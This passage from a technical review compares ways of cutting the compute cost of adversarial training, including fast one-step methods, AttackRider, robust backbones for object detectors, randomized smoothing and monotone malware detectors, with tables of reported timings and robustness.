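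The number of repeats, m, must also be chosen carefully. On CIFAR-10, m = 2 gave only 33.9% robust accuracy. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.0% without adversarial training to 64.4% with m = 4 and 58.1% with m = 8.

### One step from a random starting point

*Fast is better than free*, by Wong, Rice and Kolter, returns to FGSM but starts each batch from a random alteration within the limit. It then takes one gradient step of 1.25ε, clips the result to the limit and updates the weights on the altered batch. The method takes 2 passes per batch.

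Wong and colleagues compared three methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and general speed-ups. The last two columns come from longer runs.

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs to reach 45% under PGD | Minutes to reach 45% | Robust accuracy, longer run | Minutes, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 | 50.7% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 | 46.2% | 20.9 |
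| Fast | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 | 46.1% | 12.2 |

The times per epoch match the pass counts closely. PGD took 8.0 times as long per epoch as free training, and fast training took 1.9 times as long. Free training lost this per-epoch advantage because it needed 80 epochs.

The paper's abstract compares 6 minutes for fast training with 10 hours for free training in earlier work, and its introduction cites 80 hours for PGD. Most of that difference comes from a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which lets training finish in tens of epochs, rather than from the attack. With these changes, PGD reached 45% in under 18 minutes, so replacing it with a single step made training only 2.8 times as fast. PGD also kept improving and ended 4.6 points ahead. A team with a slow adversarial training run should therefore try the general speed-ups first, since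 they need not reduce robustness.

On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, fast training took 12 hours and free training took 52. Their robust accuracies were close, at 30.2% and 31.1% respectively, but fast training was 5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

One-step training has caused gradient masking in the past, so Wong and colleagues also checked two small MNIST networks with exact verification, which proves for each digit whether any alteration within the limit changes the answer. At ε = 0.1, it confirmed that 96.8% of digits were robust for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The robustness of these networks was therefore real, but exact verification is too slow for larger ones.

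### Catastrophic overfitting

In fast training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero, even on the training data, while accuracy on unaltered inputs stays high. A team that tracked only accuracy on unaltered inputs would miss this failure, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Without the random start, their CIFAR-10 network scored 85.2% on unaltered images and 0% under PGD. With a random start but a step of 2ε, it scored 86.1% and 0%.

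The random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the random start also fails at larger limits.

That paper argues that a random start helps because it makes the alteration shorter on average. FGSM assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between the input and the altered input, and this assumption is more accurate over shorter distances. Wong and colleagues had suggested instead that the random start helps by making the alterations more varied. The 2020 paper tested this with a modified 10-step PGD, which reached 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% for the standard version, and concluded that variety was not crucial.

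Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Stop early.** Wong and colleagues measure PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it collapses. This rescued the two failed runs above, at 38.9% and 40.4% robust accuracy, but their accuracy on unaltered images was only about 71%.
- **Switch to PGD for a few batches.** *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) does this whenever the collapse begins. Even without a random start, the network recovered several times and ended up robust, whereas ordinary fast training overfitted after about 15,000 batches.
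- **Align the gradients.** GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradient at the altered input differs from the gradient at the original.
- **Change the starting point.** *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several such methods. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and leaves out the clipping, and FGSM-SDI learns where to start.

The collapse is still a problem. *SORA* (2026) proposes another fast method and includes plain FGSM training among its baselines to show which methods overcome the collapse.

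The 2019 and 2020 timings are now outdated. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, left out free and fast training because N-FGSM and a newer one-step method, TDAT, had outperformed older methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs and tested it with AutoAttack. TDAT's loss makes each update take about two passes, so counting the one-step attack, it needs roughly three per batch.

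| Training | Passes per batch | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Minutes, TinyImageNet | Robust accuracy, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 11 | 162 | 46.7% | 340 | 16.2% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 36 | 43.6% | 81 | 15.2% |
| TDAT | 3 | 58 | 46.8% | 135 | 15.3% |

N-FGSM trained 4.5 times as fast as PGD on CIFAR-10 but scored 3 points lower. TDAT was 2.8 times as fast and scored no lower than PGD there, but scored about a point lower on TinyImageNet. These scores are slightly too high because Zhan and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best under PGD attack on the test images. Selecting networks this way would also hide a collapse late in training.

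According to Zhan and colleagues, GradAlign triples the time of fast training, and one-step methods either lose robustness or require a long search for good settings. N-FGSM and TDAT also rely on an ℓ∞ limit. Tests on tabular data commonly limit the overall length of the change instead, so Zhan and colleagues did not use either method on their tables. Many malware detectors also use tabular data, and most of their features must be either 0 or 1. Developers would have to adapt these methods and test them again for such detectors.

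### Starting the attack late

Early in training, the weights change so fast that an alteration computed at that stage will be harmless to the finished model. Gupta and colleagues showed this by testing a finished network on alterations computed from its earlier versions. The network treated images with the early alterations more or less like unaltered images.

They therefore train on unaltered data first and switch to a 10-step PGD attack when the training loss flattens out. The rule compares each epoch's loss with the average over the preceding few epochs and switches once the two differ by less than a set percentage. If a fraction f of the epochs is ordinary, the average number of passes per batch is

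$$c = 1 + K(1-f)$$

Gupta and colleagues report the following results, with ε = 8/255. "Full" means adversarial training from the first epoch.

| Network and images | Hours, full | Hours, delayed | Robust accuracy, full | Robust accuracy, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28x10, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37.0% | 40.4% |
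| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |

Ordinary training of the WideResNet took 2.2 hours, so a total of 7.8 hours implies that the run switched to adversarial training after about 86 of its 155 epochs. Delaying adversarial training by the same proportion in the running example would reduce the average from 11 passes per batch to about 5.5.

Delaying adversarial training saves less time when the original schedule is less wasteful. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the number of epochs for the WideResNet, full adversarial training took 9.5 hours and delayed training took 6.8, a saving of 28%, compared with 47% on the original schedule. Delaying also saves less when the attack has fewer steps. With a one-step attack, the same delay would reduce the average number of passes per batch only from 2 to about 1.45.

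Runs that switched too late, after the learning rate had dropped, ended up less accurate on both altered and unaltered images. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers cannot train a model to completion and then switch. This is discouraging for a team with a finished detector, but the low learning rate seems to be the obstacle, so raising it again might help.

### Carrying alterations over to the next epoch

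After each update, standard PGD discards the alteration it computed and starts again in the next epoch. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduces ATTA, which keeps the alteration and continues from it. This works because an alteration that fools the model in one epoch usually still fools the slightly changed model in the next.

ATTA reuses alterations from one epoch to the next. With one new step per epoch, training takes 2 passes per batch, but after ten epochs each alteration has been refined over ten steps. Free training also reuses alterations, but mainly within one batch. The ATTA paper reports that its method outperforms existing techniques in many settings.

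ATTA needs functions, which its paper calls connection functions, to carry an alteration from one crop of a picture to another. Rows of malware features don't need these functions, and they take little storage. One altered version of each of the 5,615 malicious apps in Drebin, with 10,000 binary features each, would fit in about 7 megabytes. Training would update these versions as the detector changes, unlike the fixed alterations that fixed-source training can store.

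*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reuses gradient information across epochs. It argues that free training's repeated updates on one batch can overfit the model if the batch contains too much of one class. Malware collections are often unbalanced, so this problem may matter more for detectors than for CIFAR-10.

Later work uses old alterations to choose a good starting point for a one-step attack. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization* points out that 2-step PGD amounts to FGSM started from another FGSM alteration, and that this start produces better alterations than a random one. A stored alteration can provide that start without the extra pass. FGSM-MEP, another method in the 2024 list, uses information from earlier epochs this way to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

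### Altering fewer inputs, and filling idle processors

Altering inputs that are far from the decision boundary adds little to the detector's training. BulletTrain alters only the examples near the boundary, typically 20% to 40% of each batch. DBAC alters a random subset of each batch, which grows during training. With a 10-step attack, altering 30% of a batch should reduce the work from 11 passes to about 4.

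In Zhan and colleagues' timings, neither method saved any time. The percentages are robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD on all inputs | 162 min, 46.7% | 340 min, 16.2% |
| BulletTrain | 173 min, 45.6% | 431 min, 12.5% |
| DBAC | 167 min, 46.3% | 349 min, 15.3% |

A graphics processor spends a fixed amount of time on every attack step, for example to launch the computation and allocate memory. If the batch is small relative to the processor, this overhead takes up most of the step, and removing inputs from the batch saves almost no time. BulletTrain's smaller attacks could still save time on a single, weaker processor with a large network. *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models* (Chen, 2025) likewise reports that filtering the training data cuts computation without reducing robustness.

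Zhan and colleagues' own method, AttackRider, uses the idle capacity by attacking more inputs at once:

1. Collect b batches.
2. Run one PGD attack on all of them together, against the current model.
3. Shuffle the altered inputs and divide them into b batches of the original size.
4. Update the model on each batch in turn.

The last batch trains on alterations that are b − 1 updates out of date. If one attack takes σ times as long as one update, and attacking b batches takes no longer than attacking one, the speed-up is

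$$\frac{b(\sigma+1)}{\sigma+b}$$

For 10-step PGD, σ is about 10, so packing six batches should make training 4.1 times as fast. In practice, it cut the CIFAR-10 run from 162 minutes to 47, a 3.4-fold speedup, and robust accuracy stayed at 46.8%. Making a single update on all six batches, instead of dividing the inputs again in step 3, lowered robust accuracy to 42.6%.

AttackRider also made the selective methods worthwhile. It cut BulletTrain's time from 173 minutes to 58, with a loss of 0.6 points. The one-step methods saved less time because their attacks were already shorter. N-FGSM went from 36 minutes to 24 and TDAT from 58 to 42, and each lost 0.3 points.

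AttackRider shortens training time but doesn't reduce the number of passes, so the amount of computation stays the same. The time saved also depends on the hardware. Four RTX 6000 processors could attack six batches of 128 images in about the time it took to attack one, but a single RTX 4090 running the same ResNet-18 had no spare capacity.

Detectors that read feature rows are good candidates because their networks are often small. On two tabular datasets unrelated to malware, AttackRider cut PGD training from 29 minutes to 11 and from 120 to 68, and robust accuracy fell by about 0.1 points. A malware detector has a further advantage if training alters only the malicious files. When these are 12% of the data, as in Drebin, nine batches contain about one batch's worth of files to attack. By the formula, packing nine batches would make 10-step training about 5 times as fast. The risk is that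 the alterations would be up to eight updates old. On CIFAR-10, packing an average of 9.6 batches lowered BulletTrain's accuracy by a full point.

### The worst attack, all attacks or one at random

The methods so far save time on a single attack. With several attacks, a developer can also choose how many to run per batch. Tramèr and Boneh compared "max", which trains on the worst result, with "avg", which trains on all the results. One of their CIFAR-10 experiments combined ℓ∞ attacks, which have a limit on the change to each pixel, with ℓ1 attacks, which have a limit on the total change over all pixels. Another combined ℓ∞ attacks with small rotations and shifts. In the columns headed "both", an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks.

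| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1, both | ℓ∞ and ℓ1, average | ℓ∞ and rotation, both | ℓ∞ and rotation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 44.9% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 60.0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| "Avg" | 59.4% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| "Max" | 61.1% | 64.1% | 65.7% | 72.4% |

Training on both attacks clearly helped. The choice between "max" and "avg" made little difference, and with 1,000 test images, gaps of one or two points could be due to chance. Neither method matched the specialists, the models trained on one attack alone. A single model that matched each specialist on its own attack would have scored up to 66.2% in the first column.

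*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* explains that, in theory, "avg" prepares a model for an attacker who picks an attack at random, while "max", which trains on the worst case, prepares it for one who picks the best attack. People who want to evade a detector will pick the best attack, so "max" is the natural choice if there is enough compute for the passes.

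Drawing one attack at random for each batch avoids the extra passes, and *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that researchers introduced this method to save training time. Over many batches, random selection minimises the same average loss as "avg", though each update is more random. Given how close "avg" came to "max", it looks like a worthwhile way to save computation, but Tramèr and Boneh did not test it.

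Croce and Hein save time by briefly fine-tuning a model that already resists one type of alteration. In the running example, five epochs with one attack drawn per batch would take 55,000 passes. Even including the 1.1 million passes for the original adversarial training, the total is about a third of what training with "max" from scratch would take.

Free training doesn't extend easily to several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh point out that some attacks, such as rotations, don't use gradient steps, so they have no backward computation to share with the update.

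They also tested attackers who combine changes. The "max" model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% against a small rotation combined with a weaker ℓ∞ change. An attacker disguising malware can combine changes just as easily, which supports Li and Li's decision to search one merged set of changes.

### Cheap alterations against realistic attacks

Detector training could save much more time if it can use quick, unrealistic alterations instead of ones an attacker could really make. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on three tasks. The table gives the average time to alter one example.

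| Task | Unrealistic attack | Seconds | Realistic attack | Seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug (misspells words) | 0.15 | TextFooler (swaps in synonyms) | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0.12 | FENCE (obeys the rules of network traffic) | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.002 | AIMED (edits working files) | 45.3 | 22,650 |

Altering 10,000 malicious files once would take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with AIMED, if the files go through one at a time.

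**Text.** Dyrmishi and colleagues trained the classifiers for one epoch on ordinary text and four on altered text. They then attacked them with PWWS, another synonym attack, which they had not used in training. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Texts | No adversarial training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
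| News topics | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Misspelled examples took about a fifth as long to generate as synonym examples and gave between a third and slightly over half of the robustness gain. Even with four times as many misspelled examples and up to 20 epochs of training, the model never became as robust as it did after five epochs with synonyms. The misspelled texts were clustered together in the model's internal representation, while the synonym texts covered more of the region near the decision boundary.

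For botnet detection, adversarial training with PGD, which takes less compute, worked as well as training with the realistic attack, FENCE. In one of the three datasets, the undefended detector missed every altered flow, and after training with either attack, it caught them all. None of the PGD examples obeyed the rules of real network traffic, but they moved the features in almost the same direction as FENCE did.

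The perfect scores may be misleading because they count only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that AUC on unaltered traffic hardly changed after PGD training, but AUC does not give the false-alarm rate. On another of the datasets, AUC was only 63.5% even before adversarial training. Gradient masking could also have made FENCE look weaker than it is, because the attack relies on gradients.

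PGD training did not protect the malware detector against AIMED, no matter how many PGD examples it trained on. The PGD alterations were much smaller than the real edits and pointed in different directions.

This is the clearest warning for anyone who wants to apply the faster methods above to malware. Free training, one-step attacks and AttackRider all speed up gradient attacks, but that is of little use if the attacks search for the wrong alterations. Li and colleagues' Android results suggest that feature-level training can work when the permitted changes match what an attacker can do to a real app. Before committing to a full training run, developers can also compare directions on a few dozen files. They can alter the files realistically, alter the same files with the fast attack, and check whether the features move the same way.

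### The methods side by side

The pass counts are for the running example, with a 10-step attack and three attacks where a method needs several. The measured figures come from the experiments above, with other attack lengths where stated. The free, fast and delayed results date from 2019 and 2020. N-FGSM and TDAT have since replaced free and fast training as the stronger low-compute baselines, although *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still used free training to make its robust models. A dash means the experiments above give no figure.

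| Method | Passes per batch | Reported saving in time | Change in robust accuracy | Detector test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 1, repeats included | 6.9 times as fast as 7-step PGD | +1 point on CIFAR-10; −4.5 on ImageNet against 2-step PGD | None |
| Fast training | 2 | 2.8 times as fast as 7-step PGD to reach 45% | −4.6 points in longer runs; can collapse to 0% | None |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 4.5 times as fast | −3 points | None |
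| TDAT | About 3 | 2.8 times as fast | None lost on CIFAR-10; −1 on TinyImageNet | None |
| Delayed training | About 5.5 | 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast | 0 to +3 points | None |
| Alterations carried over (ATTA) | 2, with one step per epoch | – | – | None |
| Subset of inputs (BulletTrain) | 3 to 5 | None; 7% slower on CIFAR-10 | −1 point on CIFAR-10; −4 on TinyImageNet | None |
| AttackRider with PGD | 11, on fuller processors | 3.4 times as fast | None lost on CIFAR-10 | None; two tabular datasets |
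| One attack at random instead of "max" | 11 instead of 32.5 | – | – | None |
| Unrealistic alterations, text | – | 4.7 times as fast per example | 6 to 17 points below realistic training | Offensive tweets |
| Unrealistic alterations, botnets | – | 7.9 times as fast per example | Same as realistic training | Yes |
| Unrealistic alterations, malware | – | 22,650 times as fast per example | Little or no protection | Yes |

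## Reusing robust parts and doing without adversarial training

Even a faster inner attack has to run for every new detector. Developers can avoid some of this repetition by starting from a network that someone else has already made robust, and some defences need no inner attack. The clearest measurements of reuse come from object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them. These detectors also face opponents, such as people who wear printed patterns to hide from cameras.

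### Starting from a robust backbone

An object detector has a backbone, a large image network that extracts features, and smaller modules that turn those features into boxes and object names. Developers usually take a backbone trained on ImageNet and then train the whole detector on a smaller set of images with labelled boxes.

Adversarial training is especially slow for detectors because an attacker can target either the labels or the positions of the boxes. An early method called MTD runs a 10-step attack on each and trains on the worse result, much like "max". *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) counts 23 backward computations per batch for MTD: 20 for the attacks, 2 for the comparison and 1 for the update. The fast version of the paper's own method, CWAT, needs only 2 because it reuses gradients, as free training does. In practice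 it was 3.19 times as fast as MTD, much less than the 11.5 times expected from the counts.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, started instead from a public ResNet-50 that another group had trained adversarially on ImageNet. They added the usual detector modules and trained the result with free adversarial training, using each batch four times. The table gives their average precision scores, out of 100, for Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, on a dataset with 20 kinds of object. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The attack is 20-step white-box PGD with ε = 8/255, and it targets the names the detector gives to objects.

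| Backbone | Training on labelled boxes | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust | Adversarial | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The robust backbone raised both scores by more than 10 points. Some of that gain came from better training settings, but the robust backbone still gave 64.7 and 29.0 with the second row's settings.

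The paper gives training lengths as multiples, which are easy to misread. Its own recipe ran for "2×", which means 24 epochs. With an ordinary backbone, robustness levelled off well below the recipe's even at "10×", which is five times as long as the recipe, not ten, if both figures use the same unit. Full training with 10-step PGD took "20×" and scored 32.4 under attack, compared with 32.2 for free training. By the same reading, it took ten times as long as the recipe, which fits the count of 11 passes per batch.

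One robust backbone also helped object detectors with very different modules. On MS-COCO, a larger dataset, three designs scored 17.7 to 18.6 under attack without it and 25.2 to 27.7 with it. A newer backbone with higher robust accuracy on ImageNet raised all three to about 32.

### Keeping the backbone robust

Ordinary training on new data can erase a backbone's robustness. Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *FROD*, swapped a robust backbone into an object detector called RetinaNet and trained it in the usual way. Its score under attack was only 0.4. They then made two changes that add no training time:

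- They retrained at most one of the backbone's four blocks and froze the rest.
- They let the backbone update its batch statistics, the running averages that it uses to rescale its internal values. In one comparison, this doubled the score under attack from 10.2 to 20.3.

A longer version, FROD-DAT, trains on unaltered images for the first 30 of its 50 epochs, then switches to one-step adversarial training. It also penalises the backbone for drifting from a frozen copy of itself. The table shows scores under a 10-step attack and training time relative to ordinary training.

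| Method | Training time | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust backbone, usual training | 1 | 59.6 | 0.4 |
| FROD | 1 | 67.1 | 20.2 |
| FROD-DAT | 1.91 | 64.8 | 25.2 |
| CWAT | 13.47 | 51.3 | 22.4 |

The late one-step phase should raise the average from 1 pass per batch to 1.4. Running the frozen copy on every batch adds as much as another half pass, which would explain the measured 1.91.

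The comparison with CWAT is weaker than it looks. The text of *FROD* presents its basic method as more robust than CWAT, but its table shows the opposite. CWAT's scores also match those Chen, Kung and Chen published for a different object detector with an older backbone. The relative training time of 13.47 can't be for their fast version, and it is high even for the seven extra steps that *FROD* lists, which should make training about 8 times as long.

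Adversarially fine-tuning the whole network seems to be the better way to use a robust backbone. With Faster R-CNN, FROD-DAT scored 66.9 on unaltered images and 25.0 under attack. Li, Chen and Hu reached 69.7 and 32.2, against a longer attack, and their training took about as long as ordinary training. The two groups used different settings, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result also depends on the backbone's learning rate. When Li, Chen and Hu used the full rate instead of a tenth of it, with the same optimiser, the score under attack fell from 32.2 to 21.2, which removed most of the benefit of the robust backbone.

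An earlier experiment is consistent with this. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) took backbones pre-trained with adversarial examples and fine-tuned them on ordinary images for up to 300 epochs. The backbones' advantage largely disappeared. The tests used unaltered images and images with natural damage such as blur or snow, so they didn't measure robustness against attacks.

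To fix this, they added one-step attacks to the fine-tuning, which tripled the training time. They then checked whether the extra time alone could explain the gain, a comparison most papers on ensembles leave out. Training the ordinary way for three times as long raised one object detector's score on unaltered images from 46.8 to 47.0, while their method raised it to 47.6.

### Two kinds of alteration from one gradient

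*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the same public ResNet-50 to defend against printed patches and clothing. It trains on images with conspicuous patches on some objects and a faint change over the whole picture. One backward pass computes the gradients for both alterations and for the weights. PBCAT keeps only the half of each patch where these gradients are largest, because those parts affect the loss most.

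The table compares training hours on eight RTX 3090 GPUs with those for Li, Chen and Hu's recipe, which uses only the faint change.

| Object detector | Faint change only | PBCAT | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 | 44 | 29% |
| FCOS | 26 | 38 | 46% |
| DN-DETR | 32 | 48 | 50% |

Running a separate attack for each of the two kinds of alteration would roughly double the work. PBCAT avoids this by using the same gradient for both. Most of its extra time goes into choosing where to put the patches, which the code does on the CPU. Training against several attacks doesn't have to multiply training time when a single search can produce all the alterations.

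Both alterations were necessary. Faster R-CNN trained on patches alone scored 1.6 against a clothing pattern called AdvTexture. Adding the faint change raised the score to 24.9, and selecting parts of the patch by gradient raised it to about 60. The benefit varied with the detector's design, and DN-DETR scored only 16.8 against the same pattern.

### Who pays for the first robust training

These training times exclude pre-training the backbone. Li, Chen and Hu estimate that robust pre-training on ImageNet takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training, because most groups use two or three PGD steps. They call reuse "almost free", which is true for a team that can download a robust backbone another group has already trained.

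Whether training a robust backbone saves time depends on how many products share it. Suppose, as an invented example, that robust pre-training takes 4,000 hours and fine-tuning for each product takes another 100 with free training, while starting from an ordinary public backbone takes 1,100 hours of 10-step training per product. A single product then needs 4,100 hours with the robust backbone, nearly four times as many as without it. If ten products share the backbone, each accounts for 500 hours. Reuse saves time only when more than four products share the backbone, although it may still be worth having for its better scores.

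There may be no public robust backbone for the network a team wants to use. *PBCAT* leaves out the popular YOLO detectors for this reason, and treats training such a backbone as beyond its scope.

Deepfake detectors often use the same image networks as object detectors, so they could start from the same robust backbones. None of these experiments tested that, and a backbone that resists small changes to photographs of animals and cars may not preserve the faint traces that give away a fake. Teams whose malware detectors use rows of features can share less, because they usually define their own features. Such a team would have to reuse its first robust training across its own products and later retraining runs.

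Sharing a backbone also helps attackers, because alterations transfer more easily between object detectors that have the same one, as Li, Chen and Hu found. Attacks computed on two other designs with DN-DETR's backbone reduced DN-DETR's score to about 34, while attacks computed on designs with a different backbone left it between 35 and 36. The gap is small, but attackers can download a public backbone as easily as developers can. An ensemble may also lose some of the diversity it was meant to provide if its members all start from one backbone, just as it may if they share weights.

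### A hardened guard in front of an ordinary classifier

A developer can leave the main classifier as it is and train a second, smaller network to recognise altered inputs. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, do this for image classifiers. PAD hardens its malware detector and its alteration detector together, whereas here only the guard learns from attacks. (The method is called RADAR but has nothing to do with the text detector of that name.)

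The inner attack has to fool both networks, so it maximises the sum of their losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L_f(x+\delta,\,y) + L_g(x+\delta,\,\text{altered})$$

L_f is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and L_g is the guard's loss on the label "altered". The two goals can conflict, because a step that fools the classifier may make the input look more suspicious to the guard. To handle this, Lapid and colleagues use two attacks from earlier work. One works only on the goals it hasn't yet reached, and the other adjusts each step so that progress on one goal doesn't undo progress on the other. For example, if the classifier's gradient is (1, 1) and the guard's is (−1, 0), a step along (0, 1) raises the classifier's loss and leaves the guard's almost unchanged.

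Using a small guard doesn't much reduce the computation this attack needs. Suppose the guard needs a tenth of the computation of the classifier. Each of ten attack steps goes through both networks, so the attack takes the equivalent of 11 classifier passes, and updating the guard takes 0.1 more. Hardening the classifier instead would take 11 in total. The guard's advantage is that the developer doesn't have to retrain the classifier, and can replace the guard without changing the classifier.

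Lapid and colleagues report that their training made guards much better at recognising attacks aimed at both networks. They tested six guard designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, and report no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. None of the classifiers in these tests detects malware or fakes. They also describe Pinhasov and colleagues' (2024) guard for deepfake detectors, which examines maps of the parts of an image that influenced the detector's decision.

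The unchanged classifier keeps its accuracy, but the whole system can lose some because a guard raises false alarms. A guard can also look far more robust than it is. AARD, an object detector, relies on a network that separates altered images from unaltered ones, and its makers reported a score of 41.5 under attack. Li, Chen and Hu ran PGD against the released model with the same perturbation limit but smaller steps, and the score fell to 0.7 because the network recognised large steps but missed a series of small ones.

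### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing replaces the search for a harmful alteration with random noise. The developer trains a classifier on noisy inputs, which takes about one pass per batch. In use, the system makes many noisy copies of each input, classifies them all and returns the majority answer. A small alteration has little effect because the noise largely masks it.

This comes with a guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy of a malicious input gets the answer "malicious" with probability p. After an alteration δ of length ‖δ‖, that probability is still at least

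$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The majority answer can't change while this stays above one half, so the system is safe against every alteration shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier, and a stronger attack cannot invalidate it.

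The system estimates p from a limited number of copies, so it has to use a cautious lower bound. The table shows the best case, in which every copy gets the same answer, with σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is wrong.

| Copies | Lower bound on p | Guaranteed length R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 22 | 0.731 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |

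Even the guarantee in the last row covers only small alterations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an alteration of length 0.80 spread evenly over them changes each by 3.7/255, less than half of the usual limit of 8/255. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also hide details that the classifier needs, which lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The *PBCAT* paper dismisses guaranteed methods for object detectors because they cover only tiny changes and are slow to run.

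Smoothing thus moves computation from training to use. In the running example, adversarial training of one model takes 1 million more passes than ordinary training. Smoothing with 1,000 copies adds about 500 passes for each batch of inputs it checks, counting a forward computation as half a pass. Beyond about 2,000 batches, twice the number in the training data, smoothing has added more computation than adversarial training would have. A busy malware scanner would reach that point quickly, but a laboratory that examines a few disputed videos a week might never reach it.

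Gaussian noise isn't meaningful for a program's bytes, so smoothing for files needs a different method. One approach cuts the file into windows, classifies each window separately and takes a vote. If 17 windows look malicious and 7 look harmless, an attacker who can change only four of them can't reverse the result. But an attacker who can append ten harmless-looking windows can force a tie, so the guarantee holds only if added content is also limited. This approach takes about as much computation as reading the file once, but it can miss malware whose signs are spread over several windows.

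### Malware detectors that added content cannot fool

Many attacks on malware detectors only add things to a file. A monotone detector is immune to them by design, because its score can never fall when a feature appears. If x′ has every feature of x and perhaps more, then

$$f(x') \ge f(x)$$

A file that the detector flags therefore stays flagged, whatever the attacker adds. For an Android app with 50 of 10,000 features, the guarantee covers all 2^9950 possible combinations of added features without a search through them.

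A developer can build such a detector from a neural network by forbidding negative weights and using only activation functions that never decrease. Every layer, and therefore the whole network, then preserves the order. After each update, the training program sets any negative weight to zero, which takes almost no time. Like an undefended detector, the network needs one pass per batch in training and one forward computation in use.

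The price is that the detector can't count anything an attacker could add as evidence of harmlessness. Consider an ordinary detector with the score

$$2a + b - 1.5c$$

where a and b are suspicious system calls, c is a common software library and the threshold is 1. Malware that uses a scores 2. Its author adds the library, the score drops to 0.5 and the file gets through. A monotone version without the last term keeps the score at 2, but a harmless program with b and c, which used to score −0.5, now scores 1 and sets off an alarm. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false alarm but lets through malware that uses only b.

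The developer can limit this loss by restricting the rule to features that attackers can add. A valid signature from a trusted publisher could still lower the score if attackers can't forge it.

The guarantee fails against an attacker who can hide features, like Li and Li's, because turning ones into zeros can lower a monotone score. It also requires that adding content to a file never lowers a feature's value. The encrypted share of a file, for example, falls when an attacker appends plain text, even though the suspicious content is still there.

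The average of several monotone scores is also monotone, so an ensemble of three monotone detectors has the same guarantee as a single one. Training it takes 3 passes per batch, compared with 33 for joint adversarial training. Extra members might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover an attacker who hides features.

### Simplifying the input

Another way to avoid an inner attack is to remove the alteration before the input reaches the detector. A program might round each pixel to one of a few levels, blur the image, correct the spelling of a text or strip unused sections from a file. The detector may not need retraining, but every input needs this extra processing when the detector is in use.

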